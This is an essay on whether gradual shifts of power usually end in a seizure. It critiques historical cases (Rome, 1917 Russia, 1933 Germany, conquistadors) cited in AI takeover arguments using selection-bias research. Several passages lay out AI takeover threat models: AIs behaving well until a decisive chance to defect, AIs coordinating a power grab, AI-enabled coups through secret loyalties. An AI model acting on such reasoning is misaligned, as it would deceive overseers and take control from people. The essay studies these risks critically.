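# Do gradual shifts of power usually end in a seizure? Selection bias in the historical cases

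## The argument from history and the cases it cites

Power often shifts gradually from one party to another. A king loses ground to a parliament, an empire to a rival state, or a civilian government to its own generals, and the shift can take years or generations. Sometimes it ends abruptly, when the party that has been gaining takes the rest by force or threat. Sometimes the two sides settle, or the shift continues until the old arrangement is forgotten. Historians and political scientists study the abrupt endings as coups, revolutions and breakdowns of democracy. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the same episodes when they ask whether AI systems that gain influence gradually could one day take control from people all at once.

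A gradual power shift is one in which, over years or longer, one party's ability to control outcomes grows at another's expense. A decisive event is a short episode, such as a coup, a war or an emergency decree, that settles who is in control and is hard to reverse. A seizure is a decisive event in which the gaining party takes control without the losing party's free consent. A gradual shift need not include a decisive event, and a seizure can happen without a gradual shift before it, as when strangers arrive by sea and take control.

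### Why it matters whether a decisive moment comes

Suppose many AI systems, from different developers and with different aims, gain power over a number of years. Some writers expect that there would then be no single moment when turning on humans would succeed. They point out that power among people, firms and nations is uneven, but one holder rarely has most of it, and competing AIs would probably divide it in a similar way. They add that fighting is wasteful and risky even for the stronger side, and that an AI that wanted more resources could trade for them and keep to the law, much as rich people do now. On this view, humans might still end up with a small share of the world's power, and might even lose control without any seizure.

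One answer to this concerns AI itself. A system with an advantage over humans may expect to lose it, because a newer model will replace the system or because people will learn to detect and correct its aims. It then has a reason to use the advantage quickly. Negotiating the transfer of a great deal of power in a short time is also hard. The other answer, at issue here, is historical. According to this argument, past shifts of power were also gradual and involved many parties, with laws and bargains in place, but still ended in a seizure.

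The answer to this dispute matters in practice because it affects whether an AI's good behaviour now is evidence of good behaviour later. A decisive opportunity to defect is a moment when AI systems could successfully take control against human wishes. If no such opportunity ever arises, an AI in ten years will face roughly the same incentives as today. It can cheat in small ways, people will catch and correct some of the cheating, and a long clean record is some evidence that it will keep behaving well. If an opportunity will arise, an AI that wants control has the same reason to behave well until then as one that doesn't, because developers would retrain or shut down a system that revealed its aim early. A clean record is then very little evidence of whether the AI would take control when it could.

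The essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes four ways AIs could have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. A single AI might be able to take over without help. A set of AIs might be able to take over by coordinating, and also be in a position to coordinate. Or a set of AIs might disempower people without coordinating, because each of them grabbed power within the same short period, or because each did so over a long one.

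Having many AIs rules out only a takeover by one AI acting alone. Other capable AIs will probably be part of what holds a very capable AI in check, and if they joined it, people might have little left to oppose them with. Cutting off the channels AIs could use to conspire might help, though less so with highly superintelligent systems whose dealings people cannot follow. Uncoordinated power grabs spread over a long period are easier to prevent than a burst of them, because people have time to undo one before the next.

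*On first critical tries in AI alignment* also makes clear that having only one attempt is not frightening in itself. Engineers got the moon landing right the first time, after learning from lower-stakes conditions that were close enough to the real ones. The worry about AI is that observing it when it cannot take over may teach people too little about what it would do when it can, particularly if it is working against their attempts to find out. Historical cases enter the debate here because they are supposed to show that a long, orderly and apparently reassuring period can come before a sudden seizure of power.

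### Rome, Russia and Germany

The most frequently cited cases are the late Roman Republic, Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1933. In each, the gradual shift of power and the seizure are worth describing separately, because they are not always connected in the way the argument requires.

In Rome the gradual shift lasted about a century. In 133 BC a group of senators and their followers clubbed the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus to death, and politicians in the city then turned to violence more and more readily. Meanwhile, soldiers on long foreign campaigns came to look to their commanders, rather than the Senate, for land on discharge. Sulla marched an army on Rome in 88 BC, won a civil war, held the dictatorship and then gave it up. Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the river that marked the edge of his province, in January 49 BC and also won a civil war. His murder in 44 BC left it unsettled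 who would rule until his heir Octavian defeated Mark Antony at Actium in 31 BC. If a decisive event has to be hard to reverse, Actium fits better than the more famous crossing of the Rubicon, and Sulla's dictatorship looks like a seizure that the Republic survived, at least for a generation.

In Russia the tsar's hold on power weakened for more than a decade. The revolution of 1905 forced Nicholas II to accept an elected assembly, the Duma, and he lost the support of his generals as a result of the First World War. He abdicated in March 1917 (dates here follow the modern calendar). A Provisional Government took over, alongside the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies in which the Bolshevik party won a majority in September. On 7 November the soviet's Military Revolutionary Committee, which the Bolsheviks ran, occupied the bridges, railway stations and telephone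 exchange of the capital, and its men took the Winter Palace that night.

The Bolshevik takeover of 1917 was plainly a seizure, but it is much less clear that it ended a gradual shift of power, because the Bolsheviks had not been gaining for years. In March they were still a minor party. The long decline was the tsar's, and it had ended with his abdication, eight months before the Bolsheviks moved against the government that replaced him. To make 1917 fit the pattern, one has to combine the tsar's slow loss of power with the Bolsheviks' quick gain.

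Germany fits the argument best. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to about 37 per cent in July 1932, then slipped to 33 per cent that November. From 1930, chancellors governed largely through presidential decrees because they had no majority in parliament. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Reichstag building burned on 27 February, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, and with stormtroopers in the hall, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without its consent.

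The same party gained throughout the roughly five years, and the decisive part took less than eight weeks. Even in this case, that part began with a handover, when Hindenburg and the conservatives around him chose to appoint Hitler because they believed they could manage him. The seizure was a transfer that the losing side agreed to if it is dated to January, or Hitler's use of an office he already held if it is dated to March.

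### How writers on AI choose their cases

Eisenpress (2024) also uses the German case, but to support nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, a short article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he argues that AI could take over gradually, with no single dramatic moment. Companies would have to put AI managers in charge or lose to those that did, and political parties would face the same pressure. His historical examples are Hitler and Putin. He writes that both first gained power through democratic processes, then removed checks and balances one after another and crushed independent institutions. He concludes that nothing is stopping AI from doing something similar.

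Eisenpress gives no dates and no reason for choosing these two men, but it is probably because both ended up with the kind of control that the article warns about. An elected leader who spent years weakening the courts and then lost an election would illustrate the same slow erosion, but nobody would put him on a list of takeovers. Hitler can serve both as an example of a takeover without a dramatic moment and as an example of a slow rise that ended in one. The writers use the same facts but differ over whether the weeks between the Reichstag fire and the Enabling Act were one more step or the dramatic moment itself.

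The most developed use of historical cases in this debate concerns conquest. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes three expeditions:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, beat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, fought his way out of the capital with heavy losses, and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.
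- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and kidnapped the emperor at their first meeting. The Spanish then ruled through puppets and put down rebellions until 1572.
- Afonso de Albuquerque helped to draw up a Portuguese plan in 1506 to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did, he had carried it out by 1513, on Kokotajlo's account.

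Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about its opponents, quarrels internally, and has only slightly better technology and cunning. He infers that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. He also says that he is not a historian and that one set of case studies proves nothing about AI.

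The conquistador cases did not begin with a gradual shift of power. The Aztecs and Spain had barely met before 1519, so power had not been moving slowly from one to the other. Kokotajlo doesn't claim otherwise, since his subject is how large an advantage a conqueror needs. These cases are therefore not evidence that slow shifts end suddenly. Pizarro's case is a weak example even of speed, since forty years passed between the kidnapping and the end of Inca resistance.

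He already knew of Cortés and Pizarro and wanted a third example. He predicted that there would be similar stories from around that time, searched, and found Afonso, whose name was new to him, on the morning he began writing. This is better than choosing three cases from memory, because the search could have found nothing. But he was looking for another success in the place and period where he already knew of two, so a conquistador who died of fever after landing would not have counted.

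Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and rejects it. He grants that history is full of amazingly successful conquerors, such as Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan, and that some people may be very good at conquest or very lucky. But he thinks it cannot be a coincidence that three men from the same tiny region and the same period conquered three separate empires, while dozens of others had lesser but still great success. He also says that the conquistadors did not make many failed attempts for each success. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to conquer.

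The point about coincidence is a good answer to someone who thinks that Cortés was merely lucky, because three such conquests from one corner of Europe suggest a common cause. But a common cause also makes the conquests count for less as separate pieces of evidence. If Iberian ships, weapons and experience explain all three, they are closer to one observation of Iberian expansion in the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo himself supposes that Pizarro learned from Cortés.

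The historical record contains many failures. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound he received while trying to settle Florida in 1521. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and four of those who marched inland reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto led some 600 men through the same region from 1539, found no empire to conquer and died there in 1542. Francisco de Montejo and his family needed almost twenty years and repeated campaigns to subdue much of Yucatán. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553, and their descendants held most of the land south of the Biobío river until the end of colonial rule.

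Afonso failed too, even in the Indian Ocean, the only ocean Kokotajlo claims he took. An attack on Calicut in January 1510 ended in a rout that left him wounded. He took Goa that year, lost it within months and had to take it again. In 1513, the year by which the plan was supposedly complete, he attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and failed. This left open a main route for the trade he meant to stop.

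Kokotajlo can fairly reply that most of the failed conquests in the Americas fall outside his claim, which concerns empires, because the peoples of Florida and southern Chile had none. Counted that way, the Spanish attacked the two largest states in the Americas and conquered both. But two cases are very few to reason from, and restricting the claim to empires also weakens his explanation. He attributes the conquests to somewhat better technology and to strategic and diplomatic skill gained from experience. Men with the same weapons and much the same experience did badly against smaller and looser societies. This suggests that the empires' own structure contributed a lot to their defeat, since they had one ruler whom an intruder could kidnap and many resentful subjects whom he could recruit. Whether the conquests are a useful precedent for AI therefore depends heavily on whether the modern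 world is structured more like the Aztec empire or more like sixteenth-century Florida.

A list of failures chosen because they failed is also biased, so it can't show how often expeditions failed. A proper test would cover every Spanish and Portuguese expedition of the period, with the size of each force and its target, and Kokotajlo did not attempt one.

Critics objected that epidemics had wrecked the American societies before or during the conquests, and Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He can point to Afonso, who had neither plague nor civil war to help him. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires. The two conquests of entire states both involved an epidemic, and one also involved a civil war. If such disorder was necessary, the cases bear only on states that were already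 in serious trouble.

Lists of precedents have grown since then to include the Norman conquest of England, the Manchu conquest of China, the European partition of Africa, the Bolsheviks, Bismarck, Napoleon, and even tumours and invasive rats. Compiling such a list means starting with something that might go wrong with superintelligent AI, then looking for a similar harm in the past. This is a reasonable way to show that a fear is not pure fantasy, but it cannot show how often the pattern leads to the harm, because cases where the pattern began and no harm followed are left out.

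The British East India Company began as a trading firm, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and came to govern much of India long before the British state formally did. Writers on AI include it in their lists of cases to show that practical control can pass to a new party without a single dramatic coup. That seems right for India as a whole, but something very like a coup did occur in Bengal. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive, the Company's commander, defeated the ruling nawab after persuading one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, to change sides, and then installed Mir Jafar in his place. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the province's taxes. The Company's rise was gradual across India over a century but included a seizure in Bengal in one summer, so any count of cases depends on the area and period each case covers.

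*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, relies on research about coups in general rather than a few famous ones. It is mainly concerned with small groups, such as heads of state, officers or AI company executives, using AI to seize a country. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, the same years covered by the political scientists Powell and Thyne's dataset, which the report lists in its references. Some succeeded with only a few battalions, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Coups have become less common in recent decades. Even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

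Forethought argues that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI could remove that need. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. An executive might build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys, or a handful of people might keep the strongest capabilities in strategy and hacking for themselves. The report uses history to identify the obstacle to coups, but it bases its prediction on a claim about technology rather than on the fact that coups have happened before. This makes it much less vulnerable to the charge of cherry-picking than the others, though a critic can dispute the claim about technology.

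Even so, its figure counts only successful coups. It leaves out failed attempts and governments that never faced one, and it does not show how many of the 200 coups followed a gradual shift of power towards the plotters. The report describes the gradual route separately as backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks on his power, "in extreme cases leading to an executive coup". If executive coups are the extreme cases, most backsliding stops short of one. None of these writers comes closer than this to estimating how often gradual shifts end in a seizure, and the report gives no number.

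### Three claims the cases might support

Much of the quarrel over these examples comes from running together three different claims.

One claim is that a gradual shift of power can end in a seizure. A single sound case, such as Germany, is enough to show this. It doesn't matter that the case was chosen for its ending, because the claim is only that such an ending is possible. Kokotajlo makes this kind of claim about small forces ("occasionally possible"), and Eisenpress makes one about gradual takeovers, saying that nothing prevents AI from following Hitler's path.

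The claim that gradual shifts usually end in a seizure, or do so in some stated share of cases, is harder to support. No number of examples can establish it if the person who collected them was looking for seizures. Supporting it requires a list of all the shifts that could have ended in a seizure, including those that didn't, and none of the works discussed here provides one.

The causal claim is that the gradual shift brings the seizure about. Testing it requires knowing what happened in similar places without the shift, and whether something else contributed to the seizure. Russia had a world war, Germany had the Depression, and the Incas had a civil war and an epidemic. If shocks like these were the main cause, growth in the influence of AI systems is a poor warning sign on its own, and the dangerous period would be a war or disaster that came while AIs held a good deal of power. *On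 first critical tries in AI alignment* raises a version of this possibility, in which a breakdown of social order makes a grab for power more attractive to many AIs at once, even if they don't conspire.

How much the historical argument has to prove depends on what its opponents claim. The possibility claim fully answers someone who holds that a gradual shift among many parties cannot produce a decisive opportunity to defect, but few people hold this. The usual position is that such an opportunity is unlikely. A list of seizures hardly answers that, because an unlikely event can still have a dozen famous instances. A reply would need the frequency claim or something close to it, or the causal claim, if the mechanism in the old cases were clear enough to recognise in the new one.

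Rome is probably the best example of a gradual shift of power that made a seizure possible. Long commands and the promise of land gave generals armies of their own, and without those armies neither Sulla nor Caesar could have marched on the city. But this doesn't show that the shift made a seizure likely. Testing that would require looking at other states whose soldiers came to depend on their generals, and counting how many of those generals never tried to seize power.

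## What choosing cases by their outcome does to a conclusion

Suppose that a hundred gradual power shifts could have ended in a seizure and ten did, and that five other seizures happened with no gradual shift before them. Two-thirds of the seizures would then have followed a gradual shift, but only a tenth of the gradual shifts would have ended in a seizure. Someone who had read only about seizures could work out the first figure and might easily mistake it for the second.

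The hundred shifts are the denominator, all the gradual shifts that could have ended in a seizure. The base rate is the share of them that did, here 10 per cent, and the other ninety are negative cases. Anyone forecasting how a gradual shift will end needs the base rate, which can't be worked out from the seizures alone, however many are collected. If there had been 900 negative cases instead of 90, the base rate would have been about 1 per cent, but two-thirds of the seizures would still have followed a gradual shift.

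Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in the way one wants to study. Political scientists usually call it selecting on the dependent variable, which is the thing they are trying to explain. Researchers can do this unintentionally, because historians write many books about seizures, which have a date and a known perpetrator, but have little to write about when a general could have marched on the capital and went home instead.

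### From a list of cited cases to a base rate

It is possible to work out how far this misleads a reader, given some assumptions about what writers cite. Let p be the base rate, f1 the chance that a shift which ended in a seizure gets cited, and f0 the chance that a negative case gets cited. The share of seizures among the cited cases is then:

p·f1 / (p·f1 + (1 − p)·f0)

The numerator is the share of all gradual shifts that ended in a seizure and are on the list. The denominator is that share plus the share of shifts that are on the list but did not end in a seizure.

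In an invented example, 20 per cent of 1,000 gradual shifts end in a seizure, and writers cite half of those shifts and one in fifty of the rest. They therefore cite 100 of the 200 seizures and 16 of the 800 negative cases, so 86 per cent of the cited cases ended in a seizure. If the base rate is 5 per cent instead, they cite 25 seizures and 19 negative cases, and the share is still 57 per cent. A reader who relied on those cases would conclude that gradual shifts usually end in a seizure, although 95 per cent of the shifts in the example do not.

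Only the ratio of f1 to f0 affects the result. In the example, writers are 25 times as likely to cite a seizure as a negative case, so the odds of a seizure among the cited cases are 25 times the true odds. This makes it easy to run the calculation backwards. Nine seizures in ten cited cases are odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 25 gives odds of 0.36 to 1, which is a base rate of about 26 per cent. Other ratios give very different answers from the same ten cases:

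| How many times likelier writers are to cite a seizure than a negative case | Base rate implied by nine seizures in ten cited cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 25 | 26% |
| 100 | 8% |

Ten cases are also very few. Even if the ratio were known to be exactly 25, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from about 55 to 99.7 per cent, which corresponds to base rates from 5 per cent to more than 90. A longer list would narrow the interval but would not help establish the ratio. To estimate the ratio, someone would have to list gradual shifts without regard to how they ended, and then check which ones writers cite. But anyone with such a list could calculate the base rate directly from it, without the citations.

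The cases that writers on AI cite include hardly any shifts of power that ended quietly. This is weak evidence of a high rate of seizures. If 20 per cent of shifts ended in a seizure, and those were 25 times as likely to be cited as the others, a list of ten cases would consist entirely of seizures more than one time in five.

### What changed when Geddes drew new samples

The formula deals with how often something happens, while the political scientist Barbara Geddes worked on the related problem of why it happens. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), she argues that someone who studies only countries where an outcome occurred gets half the information needed, because they learn what those countries have in common but not whether other countries lack it. She tested the claims of three well-regarded lines of research against wider evidence.

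Geddes's first example concerned economic growth. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments controlled unions and strikes, and concluded that this helped their economies grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and frequent legal strikes, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions or severe violence against workers. She compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Across seven East Asian countries, more repression went with faster growth and accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments repressed labour just as often in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones.

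Choosing countries by region looks neutral, but it can select for the outcome. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in this period, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the East Asian sample amounted to choosing fast growers. Sampling gradual power shifts from Europe between the world wars would be the same mistake, because many democracies fell there in those years.

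The second was Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Roughly, military pressure from abroad made rulers attempt reforms, powerful landowners resisted, the elite split, and peasants in self-governing villages rebelled. Skocpol checked some links in this chain against countries that had no revolution, such as Prussia and Japan, but she didn't check the claim that foreign pressure starts it in this way. To test that claim, Geddes identified nine Latin American countries with the kind of landowners and villages the theory requires. She counted only severe pressure, meaning a lost war that brought invasion or loss of territory, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Seven such defeats led to no revolution. Only Bolivia fits the theory, having lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910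 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

The third was Albert Hirschman's essay on inflation in Chile from 1930 to 1961. Hirschman suggested that rival groups would eventually see that pushing up prices and wages against each other was futile, and that inflation would come under control. Inflation had fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960, and was 10 per cent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that inflation rose again, so she attributed the two years of low inflation to the policies of one conservative government.

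The date a study ends matters just as much for gradual power shifts. A Roman writing in 78 BC, the year Sulla died, could have reported that a general had taken the state by force, given it back, and left the Republic standing. Social scientists call such a case censored, meaning that its outcome is unknown because the shift is still under way, or has been cut short from outside, when the data end. Counting censored cases as negative makes the base rate look lower than it is.

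Geddes adds that even a complete list can mislead. If sixteenth-century states that failed to adopt some military innovation lost their wars and were absorbed by their neighbours, every state on an eighteenth-century map would have the innovation, and comparing those states would not show that it had mattered. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, find a similar problem in modern datasets that cover all countries, when the factor under study helped determine which countries survived.

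This kind of bias can hide seizures that follow gradual shifts of power. American planters and merchants gained influence in the Hawaiian kingdom over several decades, a group of them overthrew the queen in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898. A researcher who started from a list of today's sovereign states would miss this case, because the kingdom no longer exists.

### Where the charge of selection bias goes wrong

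Geddes presented her tests as grounds for doubt, not disproof, and other political scientists soon disputed them. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree that choosing extreme cases can distort conclusions, but argue that critics often allege this distortion without first deciding what the cases should be compared with.

Collier and Mahoney's clearest example is Skocpol's book. She limited her argument to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and explicitly excluded Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. All nine of Geddes's countries are former colonies. If revolutions there have different causes, as Skocpol expected, Geddes's cases are not evidence against her argument. Collier and Mahoney accept that a critic can challenge such a limit, but Geddes didn't.

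Collier and Mahoney object to the growth example because selection bias, in the strict statistical sense, usually makes a relationship look weaker. In their invented data, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause, but by 0.18 when they keep only the cases with high outcomes. A case with little of the cause gets into the high group only if something else has raised its outcome, so the cause seems to matter less. Geddes found the opposite, a strong relationship among the fast growers and none in the wider sample, which makes selection bias an unlikely explanation.

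Collier and Mahoney instead suspect a problem with Geddes's comparison group. When she restricted her test to the more advanced developing countries, she seems to have dropped Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, although part of the theory was about poorer countries that industrialised through exports. They also think that strong labour movements in Chile and Argentina contributed to crises that led to both repression and slow growth. If the test accounted for both points, they would expect a substantial positive relationship between labour repression and growth, though they call their assessment tentative.

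They also defend Hirschman. Geddes's quotation from him left out a sentence that allowed for the possibility that nobody would learn anything and inflation would continue. They add that choosing a bad stopping date causes error that could go in either direction, and statisticians use the word "bias" only for error that tends to go one way.

Collier and Mahoney are persuasive about Skocpol, since she had stated in print which countries she meant. But narrowing a theory's scope to protect it also limits its uses. A theory that covers only rich agrarian states that were never colonies is little help in understanding anything else, and the same applies to a theory of seizures that holds only for monarchies at war or for empires with a single ruler. Excluding the failed conquests or the quiet endings in this way also weakens the case for applying the theory to AI.

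Their criticisms do not change the fact that a list of seizures cannot show how often gradual shifts of power end in one. Every case on the list has the same outcome, so there is no relationship between cause and outcome for selection to weaken. Collier and Mahoney treat this as a separate "no-variance" problem, and they object to critics who invoke statistical work on selection bias to dismiss every study that has it. Such studies can still rule out some explanations and suggest new ones.

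There was a similar dispute over research on deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to respond. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that case studies of deterrence dealt almost entirely with crises, in which it had already begun to fail. When deterrence works, there may be no crisis to study. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who had written one of the main books, said that they wanted to explain how the failures differed. Collier and Mahoney consider the book very well designed for that purpose. They also point out that in a few places George and Smoke used their cases to judge deterrence theory in general, and there the complaint has some force. Similarly, a study of seizures can explain very well how seizures differ without showing how gradual shifts usually end.

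The comparison group also depends on the claim. To find out how often gradual shifts end in a seizure, a researcher needs to include gradual shifts that did not end in one. Adding countries where nobody was gaining power would only make seizures look rarer.

Seawright reports in *Beyond Mill* that writers on qualitative methods have since disputed the criticisms made by Geddes and others, and no longer give them sustained attention. A more recent objection is that comparing a few cases can show causes only under implausible assumptions. This objection applies to any causal conclusion drawn from Rome, Russia and Germany.

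### When cases chosen by their outcome are the right ones

Researchers should choose cases by their outcome when they want to show that something can happen or find out how it happens. Geddes herself calls such cases ideal for studying details and suggesting causes. A close study of the less than four weeks between the Reichstag fire decree and the Enabling Act can show which safeguards failed first and who might have stopped the seizure of power. The risk lies in generalising from such cases. Extreme outcomes often need an unusual combination of causes, and Collier and Mahoney warn that researchers who discover such a combination may overrate its importance in ordinary cases.

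A third purpose is to test a necessary condition, something without which the outcome cannot occur. The political scientist Douglas Dion gives the standard treatment in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998), using the claim that a social revolution requires a state in crisis. To test it, one collects revolutions and checks whether a crisis came before each of them. The American political crisis of 1876 led to no revolution, but this doesn't count against the claim, because a necessary condition doesn't guarantee the outcome.

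Dion also calculates how few cases such a test may need. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first, one that a crisis precedes every revolution and the other that a crisis precedes half of them. One revolution preceded by a crisis raises the probability of the first hypothesis from a half to two-thirds. Four in a row raise it to 94 per cent, and five raise it above 95. A single revolution without a prior crisis would refute the first hypothesis. But if the rival hypothesis is that crises precede nine in ten revolutions, reaching 95 per cent takes nearly thirty cases.

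One could use this method to test whether a seizure requires a gradual power shift beforehand. Seizures in general do not, because Cortés took control of the Aztec empire without one. The claim may hold for seizures within a single state, but it is difficult to test because somebody is slowly gaining power in almost any state at almost any time. A historian who looks for a gradual shift before a coup will nearly always find one, especially if one party's long decline and another's quick rise can count as a single shift, as with Russia in 1917. Dion's method needs many cases when the condition is this common. He also recommends defining the condition precisely, because sceptics will not accept one that can be stretched to fit anything.

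Even with strong evidence that a seizure of power requires a gradual shift first, we would not know how often gradual shifts end in seizures. Oxygen is necessary for presidential elections, as Dion remarks, but nobody could use it to predict one. Similarly, a gradual shift might precede every seizure even if only one gradual shift in a thousand ended in one.

In Geddes's Latin American cases, the seven defeats without a revolution refute the claim that losing a war is enough to cause one. They are irrelevant to the claim that a lost war is necessary for revolution, which is contradicted only by Mexico and Nicaragua, where revolutions happened without one. Geddes had conceded that a looser definition of foreign threat might cover both countries, but said it would also add dozens of threatened years in which no revolution happened. Dion replies that these extra years don't matter for a necessary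 condition either.

A third reading is that foreign threat makes revolution more likely without guaranteeing it. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, finds that Geddes's data support Skocpol on this reading. One defeat in eight (12.5 per cent) led to a revolution. The nine countries have had roughly seventy twenty-year periods since independence, and the two other revolutions amount to about 3 per cent of the remaining periods. The comparison is fragile because it depends on a single revolution, in Bolivia. Sekhon still thinks Geddes was right to criticise Skocpol for selecting on the outcome, since Skocpol hadn't provided the figures needed to make the comparison.

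### What this does to the three claims

The German case alone shows that a gradual shift of power can end in a seizure, but the famous cases don't show that such shifts usually do. Those cases are consistent with either a high or a low base rate of seizures, and telling which is right requires knowing how much more likely writers are to cite a shift that ended in a seizure than one that didn't.

Cases chosen by their outcome also can't show that gradual shifts cause seizures, and even a fair list of gradual shifts wouldn't be enough. Collier and Mahoney point out that the no-variance problem also arises when all the cases share the same supposed cause. Suppose a complete list showed that 10 per cent of gradual shifts ended in a seizure within thirty years. If 10 per cent of states without a gradual shift also suffered a seizure within thirty years, there would be no sign that the shifts had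 made any difference. Or, as with defeats and revolutions in Latin America, gradual shifts might make seizures several times more likely and still end without one nearly every time.

### Lists of peaceful endings

Someone who answers a list of seizures with a list of gradual shifts that ended peacefully, such as the British Parliament's gains over the Crown or the many colonies that became independent by agreement, has also selected on the outcome. Suppose a critic reverses the earlier numbers, citing half of the shifts that ended peacefully and one in fifty of those that ended in a seizure. If 80 per cent of all gradual shifts ended in a seizure, 86 per cent of the critic's cases would still have ended peacefully.

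A list of peaceful endings has the same uses and limits as a list of seizures. One sound example refutes the claim that gradual shifts of power always end in a seizure, and close study of several may show what kept the peace. But the list cannot show that peaceful endings are normal. Combining the two lists would not show how often each ending occurs, because the proportions would depend on how long each side had searched for cases.

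The compiler also decides where each case starts and stops, as Hirschman did with Chilean inflation. Starting after the last civil war or stopping before the next coup can make a violent shift look peaceful, even if every fact reported is correct.

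## The British Parliament and the Crown, a slow shift with disputed decisive events

Britain is the usual counterexample to Rome, Russia and Germany. Medieval kings summoned Parliament to advise them, agree to taxes and bring them complaints. In 1600 Elizabeth I still chose her own ministers, decided on war and peace, and called Parliament when she wanted taxes or new laws. By 1911, ministers who depended on the House of Commons did all of this in George V's name. The encyclopedia article *Parliament* calls the institution "a servant which became a master". Britain looks like an ideal negative case for anyone who doubts that gradual shifts usually end in a seizure, because a great deal of power moved over three centuries and the monarchy still exists.

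The comforting account of a peaceful shift in Britain is old. The historian Blair Worden recounts that the Victorian historian Macaulay, appalled by the European revolutions of 1848, congratulated his country on having avoided them. Macaulay credited the pragmatism of the leaders who replaced James II with William III and Mary II in 1688–89, so even his account depends on the removal of a king.

### How money, soldiers, laws and ministers changed hands

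Charles I accepted in 1628 that he could not tax without Parliament's consent. He then governed without calling a parliament from 1629 to 1640 and raised money by extending old royal rights. For example, he collected ship money, a coastal levy for the navy, from inland areas too. The Bill of Rights of 1689 outlawed raising money without a grant from Parliament. Parliament also gave William and Mary the customs duties for four years instead of for life. William needed far more money than that for his war with France, and Parliament has met every year since.

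The Bill of Rights also barred the monarch from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Act of 1689 let officers punish deserters and mutineers by court martial, but it lasted only a few months, and Parliament then normally renewed it for a year at a time. A monarch who stopped calling Parliament would soon have had neither new taxes nor a lawful way to discipline soldiers.

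Monarchs lost their veto over laws by not using it. William III refused several bills. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse one, in March 1708, when she rejected a bill to arm a Scottish militia because her ministers feared it might join a French-backed rising. (Some writers date this to 1707, because the English year then began on 25 March.) But the last refusal is a poor guide to when monarchs lost their influence over laws. In 1801 George III made it known that he would never agree to let Catholics sit in Parliament. His ministers did not dare introduce a bill, so he had no need to veto one. His prime minister, William Pitt, resigned over the issue, and the measure had to wait until 1829.

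Control of ministers was the last power to pass from the Crown to Parliament, and its transfer is the hardest to date. In *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast list four possible dates for when ministers became responsible to Parliament: the revolution of 1688, the first mention of the idea in a speech in 1711, the first collective resignation of a cabinet in 1782, and the first party government in 1803. None of these events settled who controlled ministers. In 1783 George III let members of the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for his government's India bill as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the government even though it had a majority in the Commons. He appointed Pitt, who won the election of 1784.

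William IV used the same power as his father when he dismissed Lord Melbourne's government in November 1834, but he could not make the result last. Melbourne had told the king how weak his own position was, so some historians doubt that this was a true dismissal, but it is the last time a British monarch removed a government. Robert Peel took over and gained seats in an election without winning a majority. After losing vote after vote in the Commons, he resigned in April 1835, and Melbourne returned to office.

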